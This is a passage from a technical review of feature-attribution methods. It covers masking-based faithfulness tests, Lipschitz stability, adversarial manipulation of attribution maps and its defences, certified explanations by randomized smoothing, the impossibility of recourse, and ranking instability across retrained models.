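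| Score | Film reviews | Questions about short artificial stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, unsigned | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Effect of masking each word alone, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Effect of masking each word alone, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the most damaging order of masking | 56.4 | 41.1 |

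Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that masking-based scores are consistently the most faithful. The results on the film reviews support this, but on the stories these scores are hardly better than integrated gradients, and keeping the sign matters more than the choice of method. The test also favours masking-based scores because it works by masking, and the search in the last row directly optimises the test result.

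#### What a trained mask means

A model trained on randomly masked inputs learns to predict from whatever features remain, and the ideal prediction is the conditional one. Frye and colleagues train a second network this way to estimate conditional scores. If the model being explained is itself trained this way, then in the copy example training pushes it to use $b$ whenever a mask hides $a$, so $b$ has a real effect on the output. With masks as the replacement values, both features get a Shapley value of 1/4, and the causal objection to crediting $b$ no longer applies. But a model trained without masks might have ignored $b$, so training with masks has changed the model we wanted to explain.

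A mask also leaves a gap where the word was. If "not" is masked in "the film was not good", the model may fill the gap with "very" or "so". The score for "not" then measures its effect relative to other words that fit the gap, rather than relative to "the film was good".

#### Masks from the start of training

Models that write from left to right aren't normally trained on masked tokens, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar left such models to future work. Steerling-8B, which Madsen also worked on, learns to fill in masked tokens during pretraining. In instruction tuning, Madsen and colleagues mask tokens in the user's messages as well as in the answer, so that a prompt with any part masked still resembles the model's training inputs and is therefore valid by their definition.

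One approach defines a token's score as the drop in the output logit when a mask replaces the token, but computes it with integrated gradients, starting from the mask's embedding. If only that token's embedding changes along the path, the integral equals the drop exactly, and a single extra run of the model would give the same number. If all the tokens' embeddings change together, as is usual with integrated gradients, the scores generally differ from the individual drops, as they do for the product $ab$.

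Madsen and colleagues say that the path stays within the kind of inputs used in training. This is true of its two ends, but in training each token is either a mask or a word, never a blend such as 40% of one and 60% of the other. Their four measures of interpretability all concern concepts, so they don't test how well the token scores predict the effect of masking.

Familiar masks don't solve the problem of words that act together, like the factors of $ab$. Repeated information causes the opposite problem. If a prompt states a fact twice, masking either statement alone may not change the answer, so both get a score of zero even though the answer depends on them. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar deal with interactions by recomputing the scores after each masking step or by searching over orders. Both approaches produce an order in which to mask the words, but a single score per word can't show which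 words matter only in combination.

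## Can an explanation be stable, and should it be?

Masking a word is a large change to the input, so we expect the scores to change. It is more troubling when they change after an edit that doesn't affect the output. An explanation can be robust to small changes in the input, to an adversary or to retraining, and one kind of robustness doesn't imply the others. Scores that barely change under random noise may still change a lot under noise that an adversary has designed, and scores that are stable for one model may be quite different after retraining. The strictest standard is a proof that the explanation stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the original.

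### How fast the scores change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation should stay roughly constant around an input, since otherwise nobody can use it to predict what the model does nearby. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of scores, their measure of instability is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}.$$

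This is a local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input. For the product $ab$ near $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a tiny $\epsilon$, it has these values:

| Method | Scores of $a$ and $b$ | $\hat{L}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $b$ and $a$ | 1 |
| Gradient × input | $ab$ and $ab$ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, zero baseline | $ab/2$ and $ab/2$ | 0.5 |
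| Average causal effects, features uniform on $[-1, 1]$ | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows differ only in scale. Halving every score halves $\hat{L}$ but doesn't change how the features rank, so comparing methods by $\hat{L}$ is fair only if their scores have similar sizes.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven methods with $\epsilon = 0.1$: LIME, SHAP, occlusion, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP. On tabular data they could test only LIME and SHAP, because the models were mostly random forests, which have no useful gradient. All seven were unstable on handwritten digits, LIME most of all. In one photograph, a change that people could hardly see moved the probability of "bull mastiff" from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but visibly rearranged the gradient map. The methods that probe the model with altered inputs were less stable overall than those based on gradients.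 The search for the worst nearby input was limited to 200 tries for most methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. A shorter search finds smaller maxima, so the lower limit can't explain why those two did badly. Some of their instability might come from their random sampling, which can change the scores even when the input stays the same.

Some of the instability comes from the model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) proved that if the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, the vector of Shapley values changes by at most $2\sqrt{n}\,L$ per unit, where $n$ is the number of features and missing features are set to zero. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs. Each output can change by up to $L$, so each Shapley value can change by up to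 $2L$, and combining the $n$ features multiplies this bound by $\sqrt{n}$.

The bound is loose, at $56L$ for a digit image with 784 pixels. It also requires the model to be this smooth on inputs with missing features, and a random forest has no such $L$ because its output jumps. Limiting the model's slope does not make its gradients stable either. $\text{ReLU}(t)$ never changes faster than $t$, but its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at $t = 0$.

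### Stable coefficients and unstable concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed self-explaining networks partly to solve this problem, with a training penalty that keeps the coefficients $\theta(x)$ close to the slopes of a linear model. To measure the result, they divide the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts:

$$\frac{\|\theta(x') - \theta(x)\|}{\|h(x') - h(x)\|}.$$

On this measure the self-explaining network was much more stable than every other method on all the datasets. Increasing the penalty often raised accuracy at first but eventually reduced it.

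The comparison favours methods that report coefficients. For the function $2x$, the coefficient and gradient × input are both correct descriptions, but the coefficient is always 2, so its instability is 0, while gradient × input returns $2x$, which has an instability of 2.

A more serious problem is that the measure ignores instability in the concepts themselves. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then found a small change to a picture of a 9 that made its concepts resemble those of a 2. The network still answered "9", and the coefficients hardly moved. Across the test set, an attacked digit's concepts were typically closer to those of a digit from another class than an ordinary digit's concepts are to those of its nearest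 neighbour in its own class.

The other target was PrototypeDL, a network that compares each picture with 15 learned prototypes and computes its answer from the distances. The coefficients on these distances are constants, so the network's instability is exactly 0 for every input. Before the attack, the prototype nearest to a picture of a 2 was also a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, and the two prototypes of a 2 were at 1.12 and 1.29. The network still answered "2", even though its explanation now showed that the picture was most similar to a 0.

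The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3. A change that large is visible if brightness runs from 0 to 1, although the altered digits still look much like the originals. Zheng and colleagues suggest training the concept network against such attacks, or limiting how fast the concepts can change with the input. Dividing the change in the contributions $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$ by the change in the picture would at least have revealed the problem.

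### Choosing the map in advance

Attacks of this kind began with ordinary attribution methods. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that small changes to an image can greatly alter its attribution map without altering the network's output. These attacks did not aim for any particular new map. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can choose the new map. In one example, the map of a photograph consists of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

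Their attack looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second holds all the network's outputs in place. Gradient descent on the first term often needs second derivatives of the network, which are 0 almost everywhere in a ReLU network. During the search, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU by a smooth approximation,

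$$\text{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta t}\big),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They then test the altered image on the original network.

They attacked six methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients and LRP, with 100 ImageNet photographs each. The new maps closely matched their targets for all six. No prediction changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

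All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. An attack that preserves the output moves along this surface, so it can turn the gradient only where the surface bends. For example, the inputs with $ab = 0.25$ form a curve, and moving along it from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.6, 0.417)$ turns the gradient by about 10 degrees, from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.417, 0.6)$.

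For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. The curvature is at most $\beta C$, where $C$ depends on the weights. A ReLU network corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, so its surfaces have sharp kinks and the bound places no limit on the change. The attacks show that these networks are vulnerable, though an upper bound can't show that every strongly curved network is.

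The theorem also suggests defending the map by computing it with softplus in place of ReLU, using a $\beta$ of around 1, without changing the network that makes the predictions. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. An adversary who knows about the defence can attack the smoothed map directly, but with much less success. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the smoothed gradient equals the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is what SmoothGrad would compute with unlimited copies. SmoothGrad protected deeper networks about equally well, but it needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while softplus needs one.

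The smoothed map is the exact gradient of a different function. For example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is flat at $x = 2$, but with $\beta = 1$ its smoothed slope there is 0.27. The alternative is to make the network itself smoother, as adversarial training does for image classifiers, but then the predictions change too.

### Where the model changes, a faithful score may have to

The function $\max(a, b)$ returns 0.51 at both $(0.51, 0.50)$ and $(0.50, 0.51)$, but its gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the first input and $(0, 1)$ at the second. The gradient therefore scores very badly on the Lipschitz measure, even though it is correct at both inputs. Slightly raising $a$ raises the output at the first input and does nothing at the second, so a map that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one of them. Shapley values with a zero baseline only move from 0.26 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.26, because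 they measure each variable's share of the 0.51, which is almost the same at both inputs. How stable a score should be therefore depends on what it is supposed to measure.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss this objection using a classifier that relies on both the object in a picture and background noise, where the relevant noise varies from picture to picture. They think a developer who wants to trace an output back to its inputs should see the noisy pixels. But they think a user who wants to understand the phenomenon as well as the model should see only what the model relies on consistently, which may require an explanation more stable than the model. This second recommendation is risky for someone deciding whether to trust the classifier, because an explanation that leaves out the noise makes an unreliable classifier look reliable.

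Stability alone is also easy to achieve. A method that returned the same image for every input would have an instability of 0. The average causal effects of $ab$ in the table also have an instability of 0, but they don't show how the output depends on either feature. A stability result therefore needs a separate test of whether the explanation is informative.

### Certifying single pixels

Resisting the known attacks doesn't rule out a better one. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee that covers every sufficiently small change to an image. It works with any attribution method and has three steps:

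1. Turn the map into a yes-or-no label for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is among the top $K$% and 0 otherwise.
2. Add random Gaussian noise to the image 100 times, with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$, and compute the labels each time.
3. Certify a pixel as important if its label is 1 with a probability above $\tau = 0.75$, certify it as unimportant if its label is 0 with a probability above 0.75, and otherwise give no verdict.

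A theorem about randomized smoothing then guarantees that certified labels stay the same for any change to the image of length less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because the probabilities are estimates from a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

The idea behind the theorem is that shifting the image slightly shifts its cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. A label with a clear majority in the old cloud must therefore keep a majority in the new one.

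The certificate covers the majority label over noisy copies, so the original map may still change completely within the radius. The radius is also small. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. A certified label would also stay the same if a change within the radius altered the classifier's prediction, because the guarantee makes no exception for such changes.

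Certification takes 100 maps per image, which requires a lot of computation for slow methods. RISE, which covers random parts of an image and averages the results, runs the network on 6,000 masked copies to make one map, so a certified map takes 600,000 runs. Even 100 maps are too few for a threshold as strict as $\tau = 0.95$. No pixel can pass, because a label with a true probability of exactly 0.95 would agree in all 100 maps 0.6% of the time, and 99.9% confidence allows at most 0.1%.

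Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. For maps computed at the pixel level, RISE had the most certified pixels and LRP came second. The plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had almost none. Maps computed at a network's last spatial layer, which are much coarser, were more stable for every method.

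On the convolutional networks, the gradient and guided backpropagation at that last layer were the most stable methods. They produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To test whether certified maps point to the right place, Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and measured what share of the certified important pixels for a class lay in the matching photograph. The gradient and guided backpropagation did no better than chance, so they are a real example of explanations that are stable because they ignore the picture. RISE and LRP were the best compromise between stability and finding the right photograph.

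### Adding features to an explanation

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead certify the stability of a prediction when removed features are restored. They keep the highest-scoring quarter of the features, set the rest to zero, and then put some of those back. In one example, a vision transformer recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from the image patches that LIME selects, but restoring three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef".

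An explanation is hard-stable at radius $r$ if no addition of up to $r$ features changes the prediction. Its soft stability is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate this share, Jin and colleagues draw additions at random and run the classifier. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true share if the number of runs is at least

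$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ this is 738 runs, however many features the input has. They also use sampling to certify hard stability. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions would change it. This guarantee is much weaker than hard stability as defined. With 49 of 196 patches selected, there are 529,544 ways to add at most three more, and 5% of them is more than 26,000.

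Both results hold for the original classifier. An earlier method could guarantee that no addition of features, up to a certain number, would change the prediction, but only for a smoothed classifier that averages its predictions over randomly masked copies of the input. If each feature is kept with probability $\lambda$, the guarantee covers at most $1/(2\lambda)$ added features. Keeping a quarter of the features allows a guarantee for up to two added features, but makes the smoothed classifier noticeably less accurate. Jin and colleagues found that milder smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often increased soft stability and reduced accuracy only slightly.

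On images, the features that LIME and SHAP selected had higher soft stability than those from gradient-based methods, and all the methods beat a random selection. On short texts, the methods were hard to tell apart. These certificates apply to the prediction and don't limit how much the attribution scores change when the image changes. They are also weaker than a sufficient reason, because they cover only cases where each missing feature is either zero or at its actual value.

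### Advice that has to jump

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know what to change. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) calls an attribution method recourse sensitive if its scores always point in a direction that would help. More exactly, suppose the user can change the input by a distance of at most $\delta$ and wants a certain improvement in the output. Whenever some input within that distance gives the improvement, the vector of scores must point towards such an input. The vector can have any length except zero.

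They also require the scores to be continuous, which is a weaker condition than a bound on $\hat{L}$. Yet for any nontrivial measure of improvement that depends only on the old and new outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows why. Suppose the user can move by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right by 1 raises it by $(x + 1)^2 - x^2 = 2x + 1$, which is enough if $x \ge -0.25$. By symmetry, moving left works if $x \le 0.25$. So the score must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. In between, either sign is acceptable because both moves work, but zero is not. A continuous score would have to pass through zero there, so no continuous score meets these requirements.

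The gradient of $x^2$ is $2x$, which is continuous but gives no direction at $x = 0$, although moving either way would increase $x^2$. The product $ab$ has the same problem at $a = b = 0$, since it equals $a^2$ wherever $a = b$.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The website checks this by computing the squared difference between their average brightness. When the averages are equal, the gradient is zero at every pixel, so the map does not show that darkening the background would help.

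The theorem doesn't apply to every model. With a linear classifier, the direction to the nearest acceptable input is continuous and always helps. The same is true whenever the acceptable inputs form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Few realistic classifiers meet this condition. Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity rather than recourse, which seems right, since stable advice is useless if it doesn't work. They also suggest giving the user all the directions that help instead of one. For $x^2$, the advice near zero would then be "go left or right", and users on both sides of zero would get the same answer.

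### Retraining the model

A model can change even when the input doesn't. Developers often retrain, and training usually involves random choices. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider overall importance scores, such as a feature's average absolute Shapley value over a dataset. They ask for a ranking that is faithful, stable and complete. Faithful means that it agrees with each model's own scores, stable means that it is the same for every retrained model, and complete means that it ranks every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.)

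Their theorem assumes that for two correlated features $j$ and $k$, some training runs produce a model in which $j$ is more important and others a model in which $k$ is. The proof takes four lines:

1. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say $j$.
2. A stable ranking must then put $j$ first for every model.
3. In some model, $k$ is more important than $j$.
4. A ranking that is faithful to that model must put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

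Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The theorem assumes only the disagreement between models, so it holds however a method computes its scores, unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about random guessing.

The argument is short because it assumes that two models rank the features differently. No single ranking can then agree with both, whether or not the features are correlated. Correlation is a reason to expect such disagreement. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model gives another model that is just as good, with the importances reversed. But correlated features needn't be interchangeable. If one has a much larger effect than the other, every training run may rank it first, and then a faithful, stable and complete ranking of the two exists.

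Caraker and colleagues also estimate how lopsided the scores become in gradient boosting, where each new decision tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. The feature that the first tree picks absorbs the signal that the two features share, and the other gets only what is left. If their correlation is $\rho$, the ratio of their importances is

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

For $\rho = 0.8$ this is $1/0.36 \approx 2.8$. With two features and 100 trees of one split each, the first feature would get about 74 splits and the second about 26, and another random seed could swap these counts.

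The formula depends on further assumptions about how the trees divide the signal, and experiments don't support it well. The table compares it with the measured ratio of split counts on simulated data.

| Depth of the trees | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |

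One feature does come to dominate, but at high correlations it dominates much less than the formula predicts. Tree depth often matters more than the correlation. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction. A corrected version for trees of depth 1, $1/(1 - 0.6\rho^2)$, gives about 1.6 for $\rho = 0.8$.

They found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. They consider this a lower bound because their survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at its 10% threshold. The figure doesn't measure what share of the features in those datasets have unstable attributions.

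Their remedy is to train 25 models with different seeds and average the importance scores, which cuts the standard deviation of each score to a fifth of that for a single model. Caraker and colleagues claim that fewer than 1% of rankings flip with at least 25 models, but their own results show higher rates. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduced the share of correlated feature pairs that changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%. In a breast cancer dataset, one pair of measurements still changed order 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and their formula suggests that stabilizing its order would take about 120.

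Averaging can't determine the order of two interchangeable features, because their averages are equally likely to come out in either order, however many models are used. The method therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie when the difference between the averages is small compared with its variation, which means the ranking is no longer complete. Training 25 models is practical for small collections of trees but not for a large language model.

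The average also describes a family of 25 models, but a bank uses only one. A feature that matters a lot to the deployed model may have a low average because the other 24 use a feature correlated with it instead. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues advise reporting that model's own scores with a warning that they are unstable. The same advice seems right for explaining a rejection to a customer, since the other 24 models had no part in the decision.
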